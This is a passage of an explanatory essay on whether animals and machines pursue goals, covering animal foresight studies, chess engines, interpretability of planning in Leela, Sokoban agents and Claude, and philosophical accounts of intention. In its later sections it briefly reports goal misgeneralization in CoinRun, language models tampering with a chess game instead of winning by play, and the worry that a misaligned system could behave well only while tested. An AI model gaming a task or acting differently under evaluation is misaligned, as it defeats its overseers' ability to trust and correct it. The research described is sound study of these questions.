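These place cell sequences are the closest thing in an animal to Deep Blue's examination of positions that never occurred on the board. The cells represent places where the rat is not, in an order that leads to something it wants. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, rats had to remember where a reward was, and the sequences reached further ahead as the rats gained experience. But this happened on error trials as well as correct ones, so looking further ahead did not guarantee a good decision.

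The sequences could also arise without any comparison of routes. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* presents a computer model in which a memory of the goal draws activity across a map of the surroundings towards the goal. The model has no stored routes, but it produces paths to the goal, including new ones, without trying alternatives and rejecting them. If rats work like this, they represent where they are going but do not search as Deep Blue did.

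Animals also do not need the hippocampus for every purposeful journey. The title of *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* indicates that they can take new routes to a familiar destination when the hippocampus is not working. A rat may need its hippocampus more when its goal moves every day than when the goal stays in one place.

### Breakfast for tomorrow

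A rat deciding where to run wants chocolate now. Some birds store food that they will not eat until much later, so they may be acting for a need they do not yet have.

Raby and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*. Each bird spent six mornings divided between two compartments. It got breakfast in one and nothing for the first two hours in the other. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, the bird had food it could store and access to both compartments. The birds stored more food in the compartment without breakfast. In a further experiment, each compartment offered a different food for breakfast, and the jays preferred to store in each one the food that compartment usually lacked.

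The birds had only one chance to store food, so they could not have learned by trial and error to store it in the compartment where they had gone hungry. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, but they also take seriously a simpler explanation from the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, that jays may tend to put a food wherever they have seen least of it. Spreading food out like this protects it from thieves, and a bird could do it without thinking about the next day. In Raby's experiments, this tendency and planning for the next day would lead to the same behaviour.

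Amodio and colleagues devised a schedule that would distinguish foresight from evening out the supply of food. For example, a bird might visit compartment A on days 1, 4 and 7, and get peanuts on odd days and macadamia nuts on even days. It would find peanuts in A twice and macadamias once, and would expect to be in A again on day 10, a macadamia day. A bird that foresaw this would store peanuts in A because it would lack them that day, whereas a bird that was evening out the supply would store macadamias because it had found fewer of them there.

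The Eurasian jays showed neither planning nor evening out. Six birds completed the first experiment, and the best explanation of where they put the nuts was that each bird had a favourite nut and did not care about the compartment. Among the 13 explanations the researchers compared, this one had a probability of 0.997, against 0.0014 for planning and 0.00001 for evening out. An easier version, in which the birds found either food or none, gave a similar result. However, one of the six birds had stored nothing and another only a single nut, and the schedule may have been too complicated for jays to follow. Raby's birds were also a different species, scrub jays. The result therefore does not refute Raby's finding, which remains unexplained.

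Other studies weaken the case for foresight without refuting it. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, the birds stored food as readily in places where they had to wait 49 hours to recover it as in places where they had to wait one hour. They may not have minded the longer wait, or they may not have known about it. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built an artificial bird with variables for hunger, a memory of where it had stored things and storing habits that reward could change. They argue that this artificial bird can reproduce what real birds do in many of these experiments without ever imagining the future.

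The dispute over ravens involves a similar problem. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone tool. Later, with the box out of sight, the ravens could pick one item from a tray. They usually took the tool and used it when the box came back, even after 17 hours. They did as well with a bottle cap that they could trade for food. Jonathan Redshaw and other critics replied that the ravens already had reason to like the tool and the cap, since both had brought them food during training. A bird that picked the most rewarding object it had met would choose correctly without thinking of the box. Johan Lind then showed in simulations that a learner that could not plan could match the ravens' results if it came to value the objects themselves.

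Answering this objection would require an object that had never brought the bird a reward. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how people and animals deal with time, describes a standard for such experiments called the "spoon test". The animal has to pick a tool in advance for a new problem that it will face elsewhere, without having learned to associate the tool with success. According to the review, New Caledonian crows meet at least some parts of this standard, because they changed which tool they took when the upcoming problem changed, which a general liking for one tool would not explain.

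### The wasp at the burrow

Philosophers have for decades used the *Sphex* wasp as the model of behaviour without understanding. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket to feed her young and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that one wasp had repeated this 40 times. Dennett often told the story, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindlessness.

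Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to its origin and found that it leaves out half the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre moved one wasp's cricket 40 times, and other wasps in the same colony were just as stubborn. But wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. George and Elizabeth Peckham got a similar result around 1900 with an American species. Their wasp gave up the inspection at the fifth attempt on one day and after seven repetitions on another. A popular science book of 1931, probably Wooldridge's source, mentions the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

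The largest test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She studied 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to as many as 15 different places.

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Went in again all 15 times | 12 |
| Broke out of the routine and pulled the prey in | 10 |
| Stopped looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

Going in again may also have a practical use. Walter Teschner noticed in the 1950s that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. Such a wasp has to learn a new manoeuvre before she can skip the visit. Brockmann suggested that wasps may also go back in because prey can easily get stuck if they have not positioned it properly.

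A rule such as "after several failures, try the next step" would free the wasp from the loop, so her escape doesn't show that she knows the cricket is food for a larva. Keijzer has better evidence of flexibility from a related wasp that looks after several nests at once. She visits each nest without prey, then brings more or fewer caterpillars depending on what she found. When Gerard Baerends and his wife changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests, the wasps adjusted their deliveries, sometimes until the following day. Like devaluation, this changes how much another caterpillar is worth. But the memory of a nearly empty nest might prompt the wasp to hunt, just as the sight of one might, without her expecting any result. The rat's test is harder to explain this way because the food changed in value on an occasion unrelated to pressing.

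### How people search in a game

People can at least tell an experimenter what they are considering. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players ranging from grandmasters to club members to think aloud while they chose a move. Contrary to his expectation, the grandmasters looked only about as far ahead as much weaker players and considered about as many moves, typically a few dozen. They chose better mainly because they noticed good moves at once and spent their time on those.

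These records of players thinking aloud clearly show that people compare imagined positions, but a search of a few dozen moves is tiny compared with Deep Blue's. The players may also leave out much of their thinking. If a grandmaster unconsciously compares the board with remembered positions, as McDermott supposed, thinking aloud would not reveal it.

In a 2023 study, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used players' moves, rather than the players' own accounts, to estimate how far ahead they planned. The players had to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares, a version of noughts and crosses that is hard enough to reward looking ahead but simple enough to model. The researchers' model works rather like Deep Blue on a small scale. It scores positions by features such as three pieces in a line, extends the most promising lines of play, drops the poor ones and sometimes overlooks a feature.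 They adjusted the model to predict each player's moves as well as possible, then measured how deep it had to search.

Stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on phones. They also overlooked fewer features. Beyond reproducing their moves, the model predicted how long people took to move and where they looked on the board, which is evidence that people do something like its search. De Groot's finding may therefore reflect his small number of players and the positions he gave them, or it may hold only among players who are already very good.

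In an unfamiliar game, people appear to search much less. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) argues that they imagine play quickly and without looking far ahead. Search is therefore partly a skill that people gain with practice, although practice can also turn an action into a habit.

### What would show that an animal searches

A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets needs to know only that pressing leads to pellets and that pellets are now bad. This is at most a search of one branch, one step deep. Deep Blue compared many branches, each many plies deep, and devaluation tests were not designed to detect that kind of search.

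Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody came closer in 2017 with a two-step task. A rat chose between two ports, left and right. Each usually led to its own reward port, but one time in five it led to the other's. Suppose the rat chooses left, ends up at the port that usually follows right, and finds water there. An animal that repeats whatever choice was just rewarded will choose left again, while one that considers where its choices lead will switch to right, because right usually leads to the port with the water. The rats mostly behaved as if they were planning, but less so when the researchers temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus. Thomas Akam and colleagues had already warned, however, that with long practice an animal could learn to treat water at a given port as a cue for a given choice, and so appear to plan without considering consequences.

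Experiments that would settle the matter have to rule out such shortcuts. For scrub jays, researchers would need to repeat Amodio's schedule with enough birds, and enough stored food from each, to distinguish planning from evening out food supplies. For ravens, the useful object must be one that has never brought them food. For rats, researchers would have to show that neural sequences represent several possible paths before a choice, and that interrupting the sequence for the path to the best goal changes the choice, even when the rat has never taken that path. If a change in the value of something three steps away altered the first step on the next trial, and did so more reliably when the animal had longer to decide, that would be hard to explain without search.

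Even if these experiments fully established that animals act on a representation of the outcome, the outcome represented would be food, such as chocolate for a rat or breakfast for a jay. No animal's choice in these experiments depended on how many descendants it would leave. The results bear on whether animals pursue the things they want in the way Deep Blue pursued checkmate, but they give no reason to think that any of these animals pursues fitness in that way.

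## Can a machine have a goal that nobody wrote into it?

Natural selection and learning, rather than a programmer, produced whatever in a rat's brain represents food when it presses a lever for pellets. Deep Blue's programmers wrote both its score for checkmate and the search that used it. One view is that a system can represent a goal only if it has an explicit objective and a search of this kind. The other is that training can produce a represented goal in a machine, much as evolution and learning did in the rat. Developers of newer AI systems usually write a training procedure that produces the systems' behaviour, so on the second view these systems could have goals that nobody chose.

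### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games and no values for the pieces. The only outside feedback on its play was whether it won, drew or lost each game.

AlphaZero relies on a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess about which moves are good, and a prediction of how the game will end. A search then uses both. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain how this works in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an engine that follows AlphaZero's method. The search follows one line of play at a time and returns more often to moves that the network rated as likely or that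 have led to promising positions. In a simplified version of the rule, it next visits the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average predicted result after the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, P is the network's first guess, N is the number of visits so far to all moves, and n is the number to this one.

Suppose the program faces the position from the worked example, and its network gives move A a probability of 0.94, B 0.02 and the queen sacrifice, C, 0.04. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. The first 25 visits all go to A, with an average predicted result of +0.1. A now scores 0.28. C scores 0.20, with its Q counted as 0 because the program has not examined it, so the search stays with A. As A gets more visits, the second term shrinks for A and grows for C. After 49 visits to A, A would score 0.23 and C 0.28, so the search will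 have switched to C by then. If it finds the checkmate there, C's average will rise towards +1 and C will get most of the later visits. The engine plays the move with the most visits.

Training then moves the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the visits and its predictions towards the actual result of the game. The improved network guides the search in later games.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero |
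|---|---|---|
| Source of the evaluation | People set most of the values | The program learned it from its own games |
| Lines it searched | Every line to a certain depth, unless it could prove a line irrelevant, and forcing lines further | Mainly lines that its network rated as promising |
| How it valued a move | The worst result the opponent could force | The average prediction over the lines it had visited |
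| Where winning entered | Checkmates and endgame databases | The result of every training game, and any finished game in the search |

When a search doesn't reach the end of a game, there is more reason to say that AlphaZero represents winning than that Deep Blue does, because AlphaZero learned its evaluation from the results of games rather than from features people chose. People still wrote AlphaZero's search and the rule that defines a win.

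Learned evaluations have replaced the hand-set weights of Deep Blue's day, but the strongest engines still search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) called Stockfish 16 the strongest engine of its time. It combines search with a small, fast network trained on the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human chess knowledge. Sandmann and colleagues, citing the 2026 Top Chess Engine Championship, call Leela the strongest neural engine available.

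### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play chess without searching through future moves. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games that people had played online. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to reproduce the resulting estimates, about 15 billion in all. A simple program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the highest-rated one.

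This system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero did with its search. It could not have solved this many from memory, because only 1.33 per cent of the positions were in its training data.

Its rating was only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

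The system also had trouble finishing games. A game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, and the network received only the current position, so it could not detect repetition. Ruoss and colleagues had also counted every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in three moves got the same rating as a mate in five. With no memory of its earlier moves, the system could start towards one checkmate and then switch to another. It sometimes failed to win positions in which it could hardly lose. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the best moves whenever the top five were all rated above 99 per cent.

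This program rated moves by their chance of winning, but it could keep that chance near 100 per cent indefinitely without giving mate. The altered program in the worked example had almost the reverse fault, because it could search for a win but gave winning no value.

An opponent should still assume that the network is trying to win, except when it is already winning easily. On Dennett's view, that gives it a goal in most positions. Butlin would deny it one, because it learned by copying correct answers. The search view should also deny it one, but "without search" is a slight overstatement, because rating every legal move by its predicted result is close to a search one ply deep. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name a move directly, without rating the alternatives. In tests with smaller networks, these solved 66 per cent of puzzles, against 83 per cent for networks that rated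 each move. The researchers attribute most of this difference to the direct version having far fewer training examples.

Search still helps a strong network. In one tournament, Leela's rating was 2418 when it used only its network's predictions and 2858 when it also searched. With a 440-point lead, the version that searches should score about 93 per cent in games between the two.

### Looking ahead inside a network

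A network that chooses a move without an outside search might still look ahead internally. It processes a position in a series of layers, and the middle layers could work out later moves before the last one produces an answer. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on Leela's network, with the search switched off, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network keeps a separate group of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it stored for each one.

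They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network had only learned that such knight moves tend to be good, what it stored on h4 should not matter much to its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this with a method called activation patching:

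1. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
2. They ran the network on the changed board and recorded its internal numbers.
3. They ran it on the original board, but at one square in one layer they substituted the numbers from the changed board.
4. They measured how much less likely the network now was to choose the correct move.

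The square where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Substituting its numbers in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Apart from the square of the first move and the square that the researchers had changed, the most important of the other squares had an average effect that would cut it only to 37 per cent.

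They also found a component that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero had an effect large enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. The network contains about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple program that learns to read a specific fact from a network's internal numbers. It predicted where the player's next move would land with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a network with random numbers. This comparison matters because a probe might learn to work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network.

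Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network solved, so their results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas the search view requires comparing several.

Later work partly filled this gap. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the same network represents the player's moves up to the seventh ply, though only weakly at that distance. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers alternatives. But the effects varied greatly with the type of position, and disturbing the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect. Minimax depends on those replies, so the network may look ahead quite differently from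 Deep Blue. A more mundane explanation, offered by Jenner and colleagues, is that the replies in their puzzles were mostly obvious.

Sandmann and colleagues then showed that the network can find a winning move and fail to play it. They worked out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer chose the correct move and the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles had a winning line ending in checkmate. The network showed the same signs of look-ahead in these puzzles as in those it solved, but somewhat more weakly. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet move.

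The researchers traced much of the problem to a preference for safe play in the later layers. When they altered the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On the same positions, the search that Leela uses in training gave the correct move an average of 93 per cent of its visits, so the training objective did not cause the problem.

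In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. It therefore had a representation of winning that favoured the correct move, but this representation did not control its choice. With enough search, the full engine found the right moves, because search compares positions by their predicted results. This supports part of the search view. A network can learn a representation of winning that nobody wrote into it, but search makes its moves depend on that representation more reliably.

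### Plans in a box-pushing game

A study of the puzzle game Sokoban gives better evidence that a trained system can act on its own plans. In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The character cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its programmers had not given it a model of how the game works or a procedure for searching through moves.

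Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, whether the character would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the character would push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the agent first represented an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the character stand still for five moves at the start, the routes became more accurate, as they should if the agent was using the time to plan.

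They then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, where the character normally took the short one. They added the internal pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path, and the pattern for a step along the long path at its start. The agent then took the long path and still solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in about 30 per cent. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

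The Sokoban experiment is stronger evidence than the chess experiments. Disturbing a square in Leela's network made a good move less likely, which shows that the network depended on something stored there. In Sokoban, the researchers replaced one plan with another, and the agent carried out the new plan over many moves.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar agent makes its plans. The agent extends possible paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace it. Erasing what the agent had stored in the parts of its network that hold these paths lowered its success rate on difficult levels by 58 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for the other parts. The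 agent had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, but after the researchers used their account to strengthen the connections that extend paths, it solved a 40 by 40 level.

No programmer wrote this procedure, which generates possible paths, rejects those that fail and keeps the stronger of two that conflict. It comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. The agent also represents the targets, and its planning starts partly from them, so they help determine what it does. This doesn't show that the agent represents solving the puzzle as such, because it may represent only where each box should go.

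The network's design probably helped. Its internal grid matches the grid of the game, and the network repeats its calculations several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

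Language models write a text one short piece at a time, and most of their training consists of predicting the next piece. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of its Claude models finished a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began the second line, its internal patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

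TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how the researchers checked what these patterns did. When they suppressed the pattern for rhyming, the line ended with "jaguar". When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit" but left the rhyming pattern in place, it ended with "habit". The planned word also affected the earlier words of the line, which had to lead up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

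Not all other models do this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence of planning when Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, wrote a poem of the same kind. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) may explain the difference. Its probes could predict the rhyming word from the internal state of some models at the line break, and this effect was stronger in larger models of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The paper calls these states "planning-compatible", a suitably cautious term because a probe can find information that a model never uses.

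Butlin argued that models trained only to predict the next word have no goals. The model that planned the rhyme is not a counterexample, because Anthropic had also trained it in other ways. Its planning does show that a system can represent an outcome and write towards it even though no programmer gave it a procedure for planning poems. The finding is modest, though, since the model planned only the end of one line, and it wrote a rhyme because someone had asked for a couplet.

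### The coin and the end of the level

In the Sokoban and couplet examples, the system aimed at what its makers or users wanted. Training can also produce a goal that they did not want. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which an agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

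The agent learned to play well. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to produce a different result from the one its training rewarded.

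Nobody had written "run to the right" into the agent. Its makers had specified the coin as the goal as clearly as Deep Blue's team specified checkmate. But Deep Blue's score for checkmate was part of the machine and could affect its moves during a game, while the reward in CoinRun was outside the agent and shaped it only during training. In every training level, running to the right end also led to the coin, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals.

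The agent's mistake depended on this coincidence, and it became less common when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that even limited variety could be enough, since an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins throughout it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a modified agent pursued the coin in new levels after training with it always at the right end. The agent kept learning in the new levels but received no information about rewards there.

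The human taste for sugar has a similar origin. Natural selection and the agent's training each favoured one result but produced a system that pursues something that used to accompany that result.

The coin was on the screen, so the CoinRun agent could have learned to look for it, and with better training it did. Misgeneralization in a trained agent is therefore sometimes avoidable. But an animal cannot see its future descendants, however varied the surroundings in which its ancestors evolved, so almost every organism had to rely on proxies to some degree.

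Running to the right is clearly the agent's goal in the behavioural sense. The agent might have an internal state that represents the end of the level and guides it there, or it might only have learned to move right and to jump when something is in the way.

### Goals in language-model agents

The same uncertainty affects agents built on language models. The model chooses an action, such as running a program or taking a step in a simulated building, receives the result and chooses again. If the agent fails at a task, an observer may not know whether it was unable to do the task or was not really pursuing it.

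Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate the two. The researchers first measure how well an agent can do the things a task requires. They then calculate how well it would do if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with its actual performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has four steps and the agent completes each one 90 per cent of the time when given that step alone. It should then complete the whole task about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If it manages only 40 per cent, lack of ability at the separate steps does not explain the shortfall.

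*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well during a test because this served its own purpose. The study therefore combines observation of behaviour with probes of an agent's internal states. The probes recovered a rough map of the surroundings, including the agent's position and the location of its goal, and sequences of moves that the agent planned to make. The researchers could then judge the agent's actions by the information it had. For example, an agent that walks into a dead end seems aimless to someone looking at the real map, but if its internal map puts the goal at the end of that corridor, it is pursuing the goal by a mistaken route.

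A machine's goal can also extend beyond the task people had in mind. In 2025, researchers reported that language models told to beat a strong chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine, which suggests that their goal was not limited to winning by playing chess.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal states, can detect goals objectively. They discuss an earlier study that used probes to tell whether a network had learned from sparse or dense feedback, and took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. They object that the method depends on which examples its makers choose. It also leaves open how finely to describe a goal, as observing behaviour does.

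These are good objections to a general goal detector. They are weaker against a probe for something specific, such as an agent's representation of a target's location. Researchers can change that representation and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as Bush and colleagues did with representations of routes.

### Telling a goal from trained responses

The CoinRun agent would be a good test case, because both explanations of its behaviour are simple. Researchers could build a level in which reaching the right-hand end requires a long detour to the left first. An agent that represents the end and can plan a route should take the detour, while one that has only learned to move right should get stuck against a wall. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because an agent might represent the end but plan too poorly to reach it.

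Probes could help explain such a failure. If they can read the location of the end from the agent's internal states more accurately than from the screen image or from an untrained network, the agent probably represents it. Researchers could then alter this representation to put the end on the left. If the agent turned round and worked its way left past unfamiliar obstacles, it would be hard to explain its behaviour as a set of responses to what was on the screen.

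A further test would change the value of the run's result, as psychologists did when they made rats ill after the rats ate pellets. Researchers could start the agent beside the end of the level and penalize it for touching the wall, without letting it practise the run. They would then return it to the left end and stop training. If it no longer ran to the right, its running depended on what the run led to. If it ran as before and stopped only when it reached the wall, the run was a habit. The result would be harder to interpret for a neural network than for a rat, because training with the penalty adjusts numbers throughout the network and might weaken the running directly. The researchers would need to check that the agent still ran to the right when a different reward was waiting there.

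Leela's unplayed checkmates show why one successful test is not enough. The network represented the winning line and could often use it, but in thousands of positions a preference for safety overrode it. A represented goal explains what a system does only if it controls behaviour across a range of situations, including some where a familiar response would lead away from the goal.

A sceptic could still say that a large enough set of trained responses would pass any list of behavioural tests, as Block's imaginary table of replies would. Altering the inside of a system can therefore provide evidence that watching it cannot. A table has a separate entry for each situation, so changing one entry changes one reply. When Bush and colleagues changed the agent's planned route, its moves at successive squares changed together and still led to a solution.

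## What intending requires beyond pursuing a goal

A person can try to bring something about without intending it. The philosopher Michael Bratman showed this with a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. The man knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but playing both gives him a better chance of hitting one. If steering skilfully towards a target were enough for intending to hit it, he would intend to hit both, which would be irrational because he knows he cannot. Yet his way of playing is sensible. Bratman concluded that the man intends to hit neither target in particular, though he may intend to hit one or the other.

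A chess player who attacks a rook and a bishop with one knight is in a similar situation, because she will take whichever piece her opponent fails to save. So even if Deep Blue represented checkmate and chose moves that led to it, it may not have intended to give checkmate. Some criteria that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed for intending are easy for a program to meet, while others exclude every creature without language.

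### A desire and a belief

Donald Davidson proposed one of the easier criteria in 1963. As Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Davidson held that a person's main reason for an action combines a favourable attitude towards something with a belief about the action. Together, the two must make sense of the action and cause it. A player who moves her rook to h4 may want to give checkmate and believe this move does so. If her sleeve had accidentally pushed the rook there, she would have had the same desire and belief, but they would not have caused the move.

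Davidson noticed that a desire and a belief can also cause an action in the wrong way. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, deal with the climber by requiring a choice. An agent intends an action only if it had at least one alternative and expected none to turn out better. They argue that the climber had no alternative at the moment he let go. This rule has an odd result in chess when a player has only one legal move. A human player still has a choice because she can resign, but Deep Blue's search did not include resignation, so by this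 rule it did not intend its forced moves.

Davidson's pair of belief and desire excludes *E. coli*, which has no representation of what its swimming will lead to. A rat that stops pressing a lever once it dislikes the pellets seems to have had both a belief that pressing brings pellets and a desire for them. Whether Deep Blue had beliefs and desires depends on how much those words mean. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, counts a state as a belief if it represents how the world is, and as a desire if it represents a result to be achieved or ranks possible results. Deep Blue represented positions and ranked them, so it had beliefs and desires in this sense. But *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) warns that these words mean much less when computer scientists apply them to programs than they do in everyday psychology.

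### What would remove the reason to act

A player who sacrifices her queen may force checkmate and also delight the spectators. One can find out which she intended by asking what would have made her just as willing to play another move. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this idea into a definition, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) improved it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

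Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he could get the money without the fire, he would not start it, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

People often act for several reasons at once, so the fuller definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good. An agent that chooses action a intends the outcomes in a set Y if, for some alternative a′,

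U(a) ≤ U(a′ with Y guaranteed)

and no smaller part of Y would be enough. U is the value that the agent expects.

In the worked example, a three-ply search gave the queen sacrifice, C, a value of 10,000 because it forces checkmate, and the quiet move, A, a value of 2. Suppose C also draws applause from the crowd, which adds nothing to the program's score. A human player in the same position values the win at 10 and the applause at 3, and expects neither from A. The table shows how much A would be worth to the program and to the player if it also brought these outcomes.

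| Guaranteed after A | Value of A to the program | Value of A to the human player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Applause | 2 | 3 |
| Checkmate | 10,000 | 10 |
| Checkmate and applause | 10,000 | 13 |
| *Value of C, for comparison* | *10,000* | *13* |

If A guaranteed checkmate alone, it would be as good as C for the program, so the program intends checkmate but not applause. For the human player, A would be as good as C only if it guaranteed both checkmate and applause, so she intends both. The simplest form of the definition would imply that she intended neither, since she would still prefer the sacrifice if A guaranteed only one of them.

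Whether she intends to lose her queen is less clear. On this definition, an agent also intends the steps by which it expects to reach its goal. Suppose the checkmate works because capturing the queen draws a defender away. If losing the queen and drawing the defender away count as one event, she intends to lose the queen. If they count as separate events, she intends only to draw the defender away, because she would gladly keep the queen if the defender still moved.

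Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. The person intends the collision but not the man's death if the analysis treats them as separate events, but intends the death if it treats them as one. They accept that what an agent intends depends on the model used to describe the situation. The choice of model is less arbitrary for a chess program, because the program has its own variables. Deep Blue gave the queen a value, so losing the queen was a separate item in its calculation and lowered the position's score.

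Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition also allowed an agent to intend something it could not affect. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the algorithm. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, although nothing it recommends can cause this. The newer definition counts only outcomes that the agent believes its choice can affect.

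The test depends on the agent's own model of the situation, so at some moves Deep Blue did not intend to win. When its search reached no finished game, a guarantee that some other move would eventually win would not have changed any of the scores it compared. It could then intend to open a file for its rook, but not to win. A human player who opens the file usually does so to win, and would not bother if she were certain of winning anyway.

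### Testing the reason from outside

Ward and colleagues also propose a version of the test that needs no access to an agent's internal model. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, even after the experimenter has changed its situation, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

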